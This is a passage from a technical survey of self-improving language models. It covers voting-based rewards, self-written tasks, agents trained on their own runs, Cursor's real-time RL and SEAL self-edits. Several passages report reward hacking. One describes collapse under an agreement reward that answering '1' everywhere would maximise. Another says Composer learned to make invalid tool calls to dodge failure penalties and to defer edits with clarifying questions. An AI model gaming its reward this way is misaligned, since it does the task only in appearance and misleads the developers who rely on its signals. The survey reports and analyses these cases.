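These are base models from 2023 and 2024, and models since trained to check their own work may have wider gaps. But later results on voting point the same way. Zuo and colleagues wrote that TTRL could enable "unbounded lifelong learning" on large datasets. A year later, some of the same researchers were more cautious. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards that come only from the model, including votes and measures of the model's confidence in its own tokens. With all of them, accuracy first rose and then collapsed. Their analysis shows that all these rewards sharpen the preferences the model started with, as in the table of vote shares above. This helps when the model is more confident in correct answers and does damage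 when it isn't. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model, and less on the training settings.

Training on agreement eventually goes wrong because a model can earn the reward without answering correctly. If it answered "1" to every question, every vote would be unanimous and it would collect the full reward, which is an extreme form of reward hacking. This failure doesn't show up in the reward, because agreement keeps rising, so someone still needs held-out questions with known answers to tell when to stop.

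He and colleagues found that training on small, specialised datasets avoided the collapse, even when the initial majority answer to every question was wrong. This is consistent with TTRL's success on benchmarks of at most 500 questions each. He and colleagues recommend using these rewards to adapt a model to a small set of questions, but doubt that the rewards can support large-scale training.

### Letting the model write the tasks

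A model that writes its own questions could keep training after the human-written ones run out. Huang and colleagues took 10 real GSM8K questions, showed PaLM several of them in random order, and had it continue the list. It produced a large set of new questions, and they kept those on which the model's answers strongly agreed. Training on these raised single-attempt accuracy from 56.5% to 66.2%, more than half the gain from training on the full set of over 7,000 real questions, which reached 73.5%.

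Keeping only questions with strong agreement selects the ones the model already finds easy. Later systems reward the model for writing questions of the right difficulty. They usually have two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them, and both improve through training. He and colleagues describe R-Zero, a system from 2025 that gives the proposer the highest reward when the solver's confidence in its answer is about 50%. A simple reward with that shape is

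1 − 2 · | p − ½ |

where p is the share of the solver's attempts that agree with the most common answer. A question on which every attempt agrees earns 0, one with 75% agreement earns 0.5, and one with 50% agreement earns 1. R-Zero also penalises repetition, since otherwise the proposer could keep submitting variations on one good question.

The target is medium difficulty because GRPO gives no training signal on a question when all attempts get the same reward. With four attempts, this happens 12.5% of the time if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, 66% of the time if the chance is 90%, and 92% of the time if it is 2%. Other systems use different signals for the same purpose. For example, CPMobius rewards the proposer according to how much the solver's performance changes.

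R-Zero takes its answers from a majority vote, so the difficulty reward works against the accuracy of the labels. The proposer gets the highest reward for questions on which only half the attempts agree, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that answers that win with a small share of the vote are less often correct. A badly worded question with two reasonable readings would also split the vote and earn a high reward. AutoInteract used a stronger model to screen out broken tasks, but a loop without outside help has no such check.

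*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids the vote by having the model write tasks whose answers a computer can work out. Each task consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the model proposes a program that adds up the two largest numbers in a list, with the input [4, 9, 2]. The software runs the program, confirms that it works, is safe and always gives the same result, and records the output, 13. It can then hide one of the three parts and ask the model to find it:

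- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. Both [4, 9, 2] and [6, 7] would pass, because running the program on either gives 13.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program.

New tasks go into a collection, and the model is given a few earlier ones as examples each time it generates another. The base model generates the first tasks in the collection, so people write neither the questions nor the answers.

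The method still depends on people, who built the programming language and the software that runs the programs, chose the three kinds of task, and wrote the rules for what makes a task valid. The base model had also learned from code that people wrote. Running a program shows only its output, so a long program that shuffles numbers around pointlessly counts as a valid and difficult task, even though practising on it may teach the model little that anyone needs. The method is also limited to problems that can be written as programs, which excludes most questions about the world.

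### Is the model's own judgement the limit?

Zweiger and colleagues argue that methods in which a model rewards itself are "fundamentally limited by the model's current evaluation abilities and self-consistency". They consider learning from external data more powerful, and their method for self-edits, SEAL, takes that approach.

The trivia results support this objection most clearly. A model that can't recognise a correct answer gains nothing from judging its own, and voting doesn't help either if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. The rapid closing of the gap and the collapse in longer training also support the objection.

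The limit rises with the model for a while, though, so a measurement at the start underestimates how far the loop can go. The accuracy of PaLM's votes rose from 74.4% to 82.1% after training on earlier votes, and the votes in TTRL also improved during training. No result here shows the limit rising indefinitely.

The objection also doesn't apply in the same way to *Absolute Zero*, where the model chooses the problems but the computer determines the answers. An answer can therefore be marked wrong even if the model gives it in every attempt. He and colleagues likewise report preliminary evidence that models trained on problems that are much easier to check than to solve keep improving without collapsing. Whether the verdict comes from outside the model seems to matter more than who wrote the task, at least in mathematics and programming.

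Using external data doesn't remove the need for human input either. When SEAL learns from a passage, its reward comes from questions and answers about that passage, which someone or something has to provide. He and colleagues nevertheless list it among the methods that draw their reward from unlabelled text.

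## Training agents on their own multi-step trajectories

An agent gets outside information with every action, because each page it opens or command it runs returns text the model didn't write. But its work is usually checked only once, at the end. A shopping agent might click through 30 pages before software checks whether the right product is in the basket, and that check is the only evidence of whether each click helped.

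Long tasks also produce fewer successes to learn from. If an agent picks a good action 95% of the time and can't recover from a bad one, it completes 36% of 20-step tasks but only 8% of 50-step tasks. Many real tasks allow just one attempt, either because the agent can't undo an action, such as sending an email, or because a customer won't repeat the same complaint for each new attempt.

### What one verdict can teach about many steps

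Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains on every action in a successful run, including the wrong turns. Over many runs, the filter still favours good actions. Let h be everything the agent has seen and done so far, and let a be a possible next action. Among the successful runs that pass through h, the share that continue with a is

P_kept(a | h) ∝ P(a | h) · Q(h, a)

where P is the agent's current probability of choosing a, and Q is the chance that the run still succeeds afterwards.

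Suppose a search agent has to choose between two links. It picks the useful one 40% of the time and succeeds in half of those runs. In the other 60%, it picks a dead end, but turns back and succeeds in 20% of those runs. Out of 100 runs, filtering for success keeps 20 that used the useful link and 12 that went through the dead end. A model that fits the kept runs exactly would choose the useful link 62.5% of the time, and 81% after a second round.

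This only works on average. If a task yields a single success and that run went through the dead end, fine-tuning makes the dead end more likely. Long runs also rarely reach the same point twice, so the model has to generalise from similar situations. GRPO has the same weakness, since it gives every action in an attempt the same weight.

Setlur and colleagues estimated the value of each step in a math solution by completing the solution several times from that step. Doing this for an agent requires restoring the environment to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulated shop but not in a real one.

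### Turning runs into training examples

The basic loop therefore needs some extra work between the attempt and the update:

1. Collect: the agent attempts tasks in the same harness it will use later, and software records the trajectories.
2. Judge: a verifier checks the final answer or the final state of the environment. If there is no verifier, simple rules or another model remove the runs that visibly failed.
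3. Select steps: the team keeps the whole run, cuts it down to its useful steps, or gives some steps more weight. It can also repair failed runs, as Dou and colleagues did.
4. Format: software puts each run into the layout the model will see in use, with the reasoning and the tool calls in their proper places.
5. Fine-tune: training raises the probability of the agent's own text and leaves out the environment's text.

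The loss in the last step is

L(θ) = − Σₜ wₜ · log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is what the agent wrote at step t and wₜ is the weight from the third step, with 0 for a step that the team cut. Web pages and program output are part of hₜ, so the model reads them, but training doesn't teach it to write them. Engineers call this loss masking.

The policy gradient has the same property. The probability of a whole run is a product over its steps:

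P(run) = Πₜ P_θ(aₜ | hₜ) · E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here E is the probability that the environment returns the observation oₜ₊₁. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The model's weights don't affect how a website responds, so the derivative of every E term is zero and the gradient includes only the terms for the agent's text.

Without masking, the environment's text would dominate the loss. If a run has 20 actions of 50 tokens each, and each action returns a 3,000-token page, the agent wrote only 1.6% of the text. The model would mostly learn to predict web pages, and it might later invent a search result instead of waiting for the real one.

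### Early search and web agents

Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023), in *ReST meets ReAct*, applied repeated self-training to a question-answering agent that alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searching (the ReAct format). They split the agent's trajectories into steps and had a language model rank them, so the method did not require known correct answers. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a large model's score rose from 70.3% to 74.0% after one round and 76.1% after two. Removing bad steps from the training data by hand did not help, so fine-tuning can apparently tolerate some of them, at least in this kind of question answering.

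In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) tried the loop on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites such as a shop, a map service and a code-hosting site. Their agent used an open model with 72 billion weights and attempted every task once. They filtered the runs without an answer key, discarding those in which the model gave up, produced an unreadable action or caused an error.

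This filter kept 58 runs, of which about 25 (43%) had actually completed the task, compared with 7% of all runs before filtering. It also discarded 33 successful runs. Some of those were probably on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", since the filter discards every run that ends that way.

Patel and colleagues then turned each step into a separate example, consisting of the goal, the current page, the previous action and the next action. They balanced first, intermediate and last steps so that the middle steps of long runs wouldn't dominate the dataset. For a second dataset, the model invented new tasks, along with the web pages and actions for them. To measure how many kinds of task an agent can do, they grouped similar tasks into 136 capabilities and counted those in which the agent succeeded at least once.

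| Agent | Tasks completed | Capabilities shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops and answers "N/A" | 4.68% | 0% |
| Before training | 7.14% | 15.44% |
| Trained on its own runs | 8.87% | 19.12% |
| Trained on its own runs and invented ones | 9.36% | 19.12% |
| Trained on invented runs only | 6.16% | 16.91% |
| Second round on its own runs | 8.37% | 16.91% |

The best version completed 18 more tasks than the untrained agent, a relative improvement of 31%. Both totals are small, at about 76 and 58 tasks, and an agent that does nothing completes about half as many as the best version. The agent was also trained on the benchmark's own tasks, though without their answers, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new ones.

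Invented web pages were a poor substitute for real ones. The agent trained only on them issued almost four times as many invalid actions as the one trained only on real runs. The second round didn't help. The improved agent produced more runs that passed the filter, but a larger share of those runs had actually failed.

### Learning without a verdict

An agent can learn from its environment even when nobody judges the result. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains agents to predict what will happen after an action. The training target is the environment's text, which loss masking normally excludes. This warm-up is meant to teach the model what its actions lead to, so that it adapts faster later.

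*Agent Learning via Early Experience* also uses self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own behaviour in writing. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that reflection often fails when it happens only in the prompt, without external feedback. The paper extends reflection to agents that receive no explicit rewards.

Neither technique needs a verifier or a person to judge each run, but both need people to demonstrate the task. The agent explores from points along these expert demonstrations, which take it to situations deep inside a task that it might rarely reach by itself.

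*Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) describes a method that updates a model's weights during use. When the model is uncertain about a case, it writes one similar example, trains on it briefly and then answers. In another version, a stronger model writes the example. The model doesn't learn from the outcome of the task, so the method depends on the model writing a correct example of something it finds difficult. The paper acknowledges that a separate weight update for every difficult case takes a lot of computation, and that one example may not teach the model much beyond that case.

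### Weighting the decisive steps

In *AREX*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the few steps that decide whether a long search succeeds. AREX is an agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for questions whose answers must meet several conditions. Most of its training uses runs by stronger models, so it is mainly an example of how to train on long runs, regardless of which model produced them.

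Software marks three kinds of step in those of these runs that have a verified final answer: the first tool call that finds relevant evidence after a period of exploration, the first time the agent abandons a wrong idea for a more promising one, and the points at which it condenses its notes. The software uses the reference answer to recognise relevant evidence. Training then continues on the marked steps alone, with everything before each step as context.

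These steps were harder to learn than the rest. After training on complete runs, the average loss per token was 0.232 on ordinary steps and between 0.277 and 0.300 on the marked ones. Lu and colleagues also give the marked steps a bonus during reinforcement learning. Step j of attempt i gets the weight

Aᵢⱼ = Aᵢ + λ · Bᵢⱼ

where Aᵢ is the usual GRPO weight for the whole attempt, Bᵢⱼ is 1 for a marked step in a successful run and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. When only one attempt in four succeeds, for example, a λ of 0.5 raises the weight of that attempt's marked steps from 1.73 to 2.23. The update averages over the steps within each run before averaging over runs, so a long run doesn't count for more than a short one.

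The larger AREX model, with 122 billion weights, answered 82.5% of questions on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Accuracy was 74.1% when the extra training went to randomly chosen steps instead of marked ones, with the same amount of training text, and 79.4% when standard GRPO replaced the step-based version. These results come from one benchmark, but they suggest that the choice of steps matters more than the findings of Aksitov and colleagues would indicate. The two are compatible if the benefit comes from more practice on the rare important steps rather than from removing the bad ones.

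A preliminary experiment with AREX is closer to self-training. Lu and colleagues first trained the large model on the original browsing runs. They then had this intermediate agent attempt the same problems again and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the accepted runs. This copy scored 57.1% on BrowseComp, compared with 52.3% for a model trained directly on the original runs. Both versions used a simplified setup without the marked steps, which is why the scores are so much lower.

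The new runs may be easier to learn from because they are closer to what the model would write anyway, as Singh and colleagues argued, or because they contain cleaner reasoning and more consistent decisions. Lu and colleagues didn't separate these explanations, and they left the step out of the final AREX training. The intermediate agent also learned its browsing skills from runs by stronger models, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have made this progress alone.

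### When training on own runs did not help

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. RSIGym is an environment in which one AI model acts as a researcher and tries to improve another. The researcher gets a budget, usually $500, for generating data, training and testing. Depending on the experiment, it may change the training data, the training settings, the harness or all three.

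In one experiment, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, acted as the researcher and tried to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open base model. It could change only the training data. The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Claude had no internet access, so it wrote its own practice tasks. It collected about 2,600 trajectories and trained nine versions of the model.

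Most of the early versions were worse than the original model. Modern models usually write their reasoning in a separate field from the visible reply, but the training data merged the two. Every example therefore had an empty reasoning field, and the model learned not to reason. The researcher tested five versions with this error, which scored between 3.4% and 5.6%, whereas the original model scores 10.5% in the official test. The training set grew from 45 to 1,691 examples during this period without affecting the score.

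Opus 5 eventually found the error and trained a version on 690 of the base model's own trajectories, with the reasoning in the right field. That version scored 10.1% in the researcher's own test, so fixing the format recovered most of the lost performance. In the official test, with three attempts per task, it succeeded in 21 of 267 attempts, while the original model succeeded in 28.

A difference of 7 attempts could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that the training did harm, but 690 trajectories brought no visible benefit. Meng and colleagues explain that, with the rest of the training recipe fixed, the researcher could do little more than reproduce what the base model already did. The formula for kept actions also predicts this when the runs in the training set differ little from the model's usual behaviour.

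With internet access, changing only the data had similarly small effects. Opus 5 gained 6 successes in 300 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and lost 5 in 267 on Terminal-Bench.

More training also seldom helped in smaller comparisons within experiments where the researcher could change everything. The more heavily trained version scored lower in eight of ten comparisons and gained a single task in the other two. Training helped a great deal in one case, where the researcher was a DeepSeek model. An early version had produced malformed tool calls. After training on 227 trajectories, the model followed the tool format more reliably, and its success rate on 30 software tasks was 60.0%, compared with 34.4% for the untrained weights in the same harness. But the rules allowed the researcher to generate data with stronger models, so this result isn't evidence that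 training on a model's own runs helps.

### A small test that misled the researcher

Meng and colleagues also had a model try to improve itself. Qwen3.8-27B, another open model, designed the experiments for its own training and compared several versions of itself on six tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of office, finance and science work.

| Version | Score on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.5816 |
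| Fine-tuned on 472 examples | 0.7500 |
| Fine-tuned on 856 examples | 0.5833 |
| Fine-tuned on 472 examples, with less reasoning | 0.3333 |

On these numbers, training on 472 examples helped far more than training on 856, and the model chose the version trained on 472. That version scored 0.5626 on all 37 tasks, slightly below the original's 0.5666. Picking the best of several versions on a handful of tasks favours the luckiest one, so its advantage was likely to shrink in a larger test. The researcher cancelled the full test of the version trained on 856 examples, so nobody knows which training set was better overall.

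RSIGym's results come from single runs, so they don't show how often such loops fail. They do show that a loop can complete training, comparison and selection without producing any improvement. Changes to the harness were more productive in some cases. With the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Instruct fixed, Opus 5 rewrote an existing harness so that the agent would continue after cut-off output and check its work with commands before finishing. The success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 30.3% to 40.8%, and the number of tasks solved on all three attempts rose from 15 to 26. The data experiments used a different model, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

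### Learning from tasks that come only once

All these experiments used environments that researchers could restart. *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), presents a system for agents already in use, which see each situation once. GRPO doesn't work for these agents because it compares several attempts at the same task.

With so little data, CLaaS tries to get more than one update out of each run:

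1. The agent handles a request through an ordinary chat interface, and a verifier scores the result.
2. The run and its score go into a replay buffer, a store of up to 512 recent examples.
3. Once the buffer holds at least 32 examples, a training program repeatedly draws 32 at random and uses them to update a LoRA adapter.
4. The system loads the new adapter into the live model while the agent keeps working.
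5. An example leaves the buffer after a set number of updates, or earlier if the buffer is full.

A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario takes 30 to 60 seconds, so training on a second chip barely slows the agent down. But the model has changed since it produced the older runs, so those runs are off-policy. The program corrects for this much as RAFT++ does.

Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on Qwen3-8B. Each of 100 scenarios gave the model several rules to follow, and a second model tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three tries per scenario and learned from its earlier attempts. The untrained model resisted 54.3% of attacks when the attacker had one try and 27.2% when it had three.

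The scenarios came in five groups of 20. After each group, Fallah and colleagues tested the model on all five. The results in this table are averages over nine trials with three tries per attack.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Loss on earlier groups, in points | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past feedback in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
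| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ is a variant of the plain policy gradient. In SDPO, the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, the model rereads its attempt with feedback in the prompt. SDPO did best by a wide margin, probably because the feedback contains more information than a single score. After a failure, for example, the model reads that the user's request was an attack and that the system's rules take priority.

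The final success rate includes scenarios the model had already trained on, so the 61.2% on new groups is a better measure of how well its training generalized. That is still more than twice the untrained model's score.

Reusing old runs made a large difference. With SDPO, the final success rate rose from 45.3% when examples stayed in the buffer for one update to 68.4% with 25 updates and 75.2% with 50. With REINFORCE++, it rose from 31.2% to 43.9% when the limit went from one update to 25, but training collapsed at a limit of 50. An agent that learns from single attempts therefore has to reuse them, and how long it can do so safely depends on the training method.

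Putting past feedback in the prompt didn't help, but the system used a simple form of memory. It added every new record until the prompt reached 20,000 tokens, then dropped the oldest ones. Selecting the relevant records might have worked better.

The test was also easier than real use because every scenario came with a small program that checked the reply against the rules, which a live customer-service agent doesn't have. The scenarios were short conversations without long sequences of actions. The loss on earlier groups was measured only on attacks of the same kind, so it doesn't show whether the model became worse at anything else.

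### User reactions as the verdict

When an agent is in live use, its users can take the place of the missing verifier. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), published by the software company Cursor in March 2026, describes how this works for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Cursor's programming tool already records how users respond to the model's work.

Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then runs coding tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours. This is reinforcement learning, so the model learns from its bad responses as well as its good ones.

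The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. CLaaS has few runs, so it reuses old ones. Cursor has far more data, but users' reactions are such a noisy signal that each update needs a very large batch.

Jackson and colleagues prefer real users to simulated ones because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. They tested new versions of Composer 1.5 against the old on live users. With the new versions, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These improvements are small, and the company reported them itself without error margins. But unlike the benchmark results, they were measured on the tasks people actually use the product for.

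Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding interactions that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because a discarded interaction couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Fine-tuning only on successes wouldn't create this incentive, because failed and discarded interactions both leave the weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a discarded interaction avoids the penalty for failure, so the rules for discarding data become part of the reward.

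The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often right, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, so the model would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that edits were declining and changed the reward.

Users can expose this kind of behaviour because they complain when the work doesn't get done, while a benchmark records a higher score. That only helps if the developer measures the right reactions, since a user who accepts an edit without noticing it's bad gives the same signal as one who accepts a good edit.

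Most users currently respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours. Each response would then be a clearer judgement, because the user would see finished work, but it would also cover many more steps.

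## Having the model write its own fine-tuning data

An agent won't learn the contents of a new manual or price list from its own attempts. Getting that information into the weights requires turning the document into training examples. A language model can write these itself, and researchers have trained models to write better ones.

### Why a single text teaches so little

The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on the unchanged document. Zweiger and colleagues tried this with SQuAD, a collection of short Wikipedia passages with questions about each one. With no passage in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage.

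The training loss explains why this does so little. Suppose a passage reads "The engineer Mary Voss built the Cape Orrin lighthouse in 1874." Training makes each token more likely after the tokens before it, so the model gets better at continuing "The engineer Mary Voss built the" with "Cape Orrin lighthouse". But if a user asks who built the lighthouse, the model has to produce "Mary Voss" after the lighthouse's name, which the passage never trains it to do.

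Other sentences can fill the gap. "The Cape Orrin lighthouse is the work of Mary Voss" trains the model to name the engineer when given the building. "Cape Orrin's lighthouse is older than the Eiffel Tower" connects the new fact to one the model has already learned. During its original training, a model usually needs hundreds or thousands of different wordings of a fact to learn it, but a company manual may state a fact only once.

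*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes learning from such small collections as highly data-inefficient. It proposes synthetic continued pretraining, in which a language model expands a few documents into a much larger collection and the model being taught then continues its ordinary training on that collection. Yang's program, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and concepts in a document and has a language model write about the connections between them. This produces varied text because the number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of items. A document with 20 items has 190 pairs to write about.

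Deductive closure training, an earlier method that Zweiger and colleagues build on, has the model list several implications of a passage to train on. The list can contain logical consequences, inferences or restatements. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the implications itself, training on them together with the passage raised its accuracy to 39.7%. Zweiger and colleagues didn't check the implications against the passage, so if the model misread the passage, it trained on the mistake.

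### Rewarding text that teaches well

In those methods, people write the instruction and the model follows it, but the model gets no feedback on which implications are worth writing down. SEAL (self-adapting language models), by Zweiger and colleagues, uses two nested loops to measure how much the model learns from its own text and to train it to write text it learns more from.

The inner loop tests one self-edit, which for SQuAD is a list of implications:

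1. The model reads a passage and writes the list.
2. Software splits the list into separate lines, each of which becomes a short training document.
3. Fine-tuning on these documents trains a LoRA adapter.
4. The model with the adapter answers the questions about the passage, which it can no longer see, and GPT-4.1 compares its answers with the reference answers.

The outer loop trains the model to write better lists. For each of 50 passages, it samples five self-edits and runs the inner loop three times on each, because results vary between runs. It keeps the self-edit with the best average for each passage, fine-tunes the model on these 50 self-edits, and discards the adapters. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds.

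Here every passage contributes its best self-edit, even if the model learned little from it, whereas ordinary rejection sampling skips a problem when every attempt fails.

### The objective, and why old rewards go stale

Let C be the passage, τ the questions about it and SE a self-edit. SEAL tries to maximize

J(θ) = E_(C, τ) E_(SE ~ P_θ(· | C)) [ r(SE, τ, θ) ]

where r is 1 if training on the self-edit improves the model's answers and 0 if it doesn't. The weights θ appear twice. They determine which self-edits the model writes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and they also determine the reward, because the model that wrote the text is the one that has to learn from it. The gradient therefore has two parts:

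∇J = E[ r · ∇log P_θ(SE | C) ] + E[ ∇r ]

The second part describes how the value of a given self-edit changes with the weights. SEAL drops this part and treats the reward as fixed, because the reward comes from counting correct answers after a whole fine-tuning run, and a count has no usable gradient. This leaves the standard policy gradient. With rewards of 0 and 1, it amounts to fine-tuning on the self-edits that worked, which is ReST-EM.

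The reward for a self-edit still changes as the model does, because it measures the edit's effect on one particular set of weights. The correctness of a solution to an equation, by contrast, doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a list of implications raises a model's accuracy on questions about a passage from 40% to 60% and receives a reward of 1. If the next version of the model already answers 60% of the questions correctly, the same list may add nothing, in which case the stored reward is out of date and should be 0.

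CLaaS, the system for agents in live use, can reuse old runs because it corrects for changes in how likely the model is to produce them. That correction wouldn't help SEAL, because the value of an old self-edit has changed as well as its probability. SEAL therefore writes and tests new self-edits with the current model in every round.

Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO and PPO, but training was unstable, so they switched to ReST-EM. Noisy rewards may have been part of the problem. A test passage has only about five questions, so one lucky answer changes the measured accuracy by 20 points.

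### Results on new facts

The test used 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one version, the model learned a single passage at a time. In the other, it learned all 200 in one training run, with five self-edits per passage.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications by the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
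| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

For single passages, reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 7.3 points compared with using lists it wrote before that training. The lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is about 7 questions out of 974 and could easily be chance. Further rounds added little.

With 200 passages, SEAL's advantage over the untrained lists shrinks to 2.8 points. Zweiger and colleagues suspect that updates for different passages interfere with each other. Still, the model had practised writing only one list for one passage, so the remaining gain suggests that the skill carries over to larger collections.

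These figures come from the first version of the paper (June 2025). A secondary summary, SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)*, gives a score of about 58% for the 200 passages, so a later version probably changed that experiment. The comparison with GPT-4.1 on 200 passages is therefore uncertain, since the ranking could have changed too if the new training procedure helped every method.

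After training, the model's lists also became longer and more detailed. Zweiger and colleagues tested whether length alone explained the improvement by trying other instructions for single passages.

| Instruction to the model | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
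| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Adding the word "long" to the instruction or asking for rewrites helped more than two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original instruction. A better prompt could therefore have produced much of SEAL's headline improvement. Reinforcement learning still improved results with all five instructions, by 6 to 11 points for four of them and 2.5 for the other. GPT-4.1 got only the original instruction, so it is unknown how its data would compare with SEAL's under the best instruction.

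### Choosing training settings for puzzles

A second experiment used coloured-grid puzzles from ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), and the self-edit contained settings instead of facts. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. A small model can get better at a puzzle by briefly training on the example pairs and on rotated, mirrored or resized copies of them.

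Zweiger and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct read a puzzle's examples and choose the settings for fine-tuning on them. It selected which of four kinds of data augmentation to use, whether to compute the loss on all tokens or only the answer, the learning rate, and the number of passes over the data. Software then trained an adapter with those settings and checked the adapted model's answer to the puzzle.

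The model practised on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each, and trained on those that led to a correct answer. On eight other puzzles, 29 of its 40 self-edits (72.5%) succeeded, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. Without any training on the examples, the model solved none of the puzzles.

The eight puzzles were an easy selection because Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones the model could solve with the best known settings, which therefore scored 100%. A person had found those settings, and they were the same for every puzzle, so the model could have done well by learning one good combination without adapting it to each puzzle. People had also written all the tools on the form. The experiment shows that a model can learn to fill in this form better than it does at first, but it provides little evidence about ARC in general.

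### What SEAL costs

Comparing an answer with an answer key takes almost no time, but SEAL has to train and test a model to score each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. With five self-edits per passage and three runs of each, a round on 50 passages requires doing this 750 times. That takes about six hours on two H100 GPUs, or roughly seven minutes per passage.

The method also requires human labour, because every training passage needs questions with reference answers to produce a reward. VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* reports that the method needs "minimal supervision". That is fair for this experiment, which trained on at most 100 passages, and after training the model can write a self-edit for a new passage without questions. But SQuAD's questions cover short facts stated in the passage. To teach a model to study legal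 contracts or software manuals, a team would probably need questions that test what its users want to know.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest having the model write the questions too, while it can still see the passage. This would remove the need for human-written questions, but if the model overlooks a point when it writes the implications, it will probably leave it out of the questions as well, and the omission won't show up in the reward.

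### Letting the model invent the kind of material

SEAL improves how well the model carries out an instruction, but a person still decides whether to ask for implications, rewrites or questions. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had the model make that choice because it made such a difference. Their idea comes from open-ended search, where a program keeps proposing new solutions and uses the results to guide its next proposals.

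In each round, the model writes five templates, each containing an instruction for creating training text and the settings for training on it. The model follows each template three times for each of 50 passages, which gives 750 self-edits. Each self-edit is used to train a separate copy of the model, and the copies' scores determine which templates and texts the model learns to produce in the next round.

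One version of the system has no memory of earlier templates except what training has left in the weights. The other keeps an archive and shows the model the two best and two worst templates so far. Cheong and colleagues rank them by accuracy and also record how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A template that raises a model's score from 30% to 44% has a gain of 0.2, because it closes a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

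The model was Qwen3-8B, which can reason before it answers. Older models and models without this ability often failed to produce usable templates. Without the archive, the system did about as well as SEAL's instruction to list implications. With the archive, it did better, peaking at 45.1%, but SEAL's instruction to rewrite the passage reached 50.3%. None of these scores are comparable with the earlier tables, because they come from new runs that used 750 self-edits per round, three times as many as the original SEAL experiment, and trained on the model's text without the original passage.

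The archive started with four of SEAL's human-written templates, two good and two bad. So the better version had human examples to learn from, but it still didn't match the best human instruction.

Lack of variety limited both versions. The model soon kept proposing nearly the same templates. The archive made the results steadier at first, but it could also speed up this narrowing, probably because the model imitated the best templates it saw. Cheong and colleagues conclude that such a system may need an explicit reward for novelty.

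RAFT++ also lost variety when it trained only on successes, but the loss is more harmful here because a search for new methods has nothing new to test once all the proposals are alike. A maths model can still solve many problems with one reliable method.

### Letting the model choose where to store it

When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another and kept each change, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this damage by having the model choose which of its weights to change. Their system, SCoL, has the model read a passage and name up to ten of its layers, which process text in sequence and each have their own weights. Software then adds LoRA adapters to only those layers and trains the adapters.

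A model already trained with SEAL writes the implications for every passage in advance, and all the candidates use this same text and the same training settings. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the choice of layers.

The reward includes both learning and forgetting:

r = A_new − λ · (average drop in accuracy on earlier passages)

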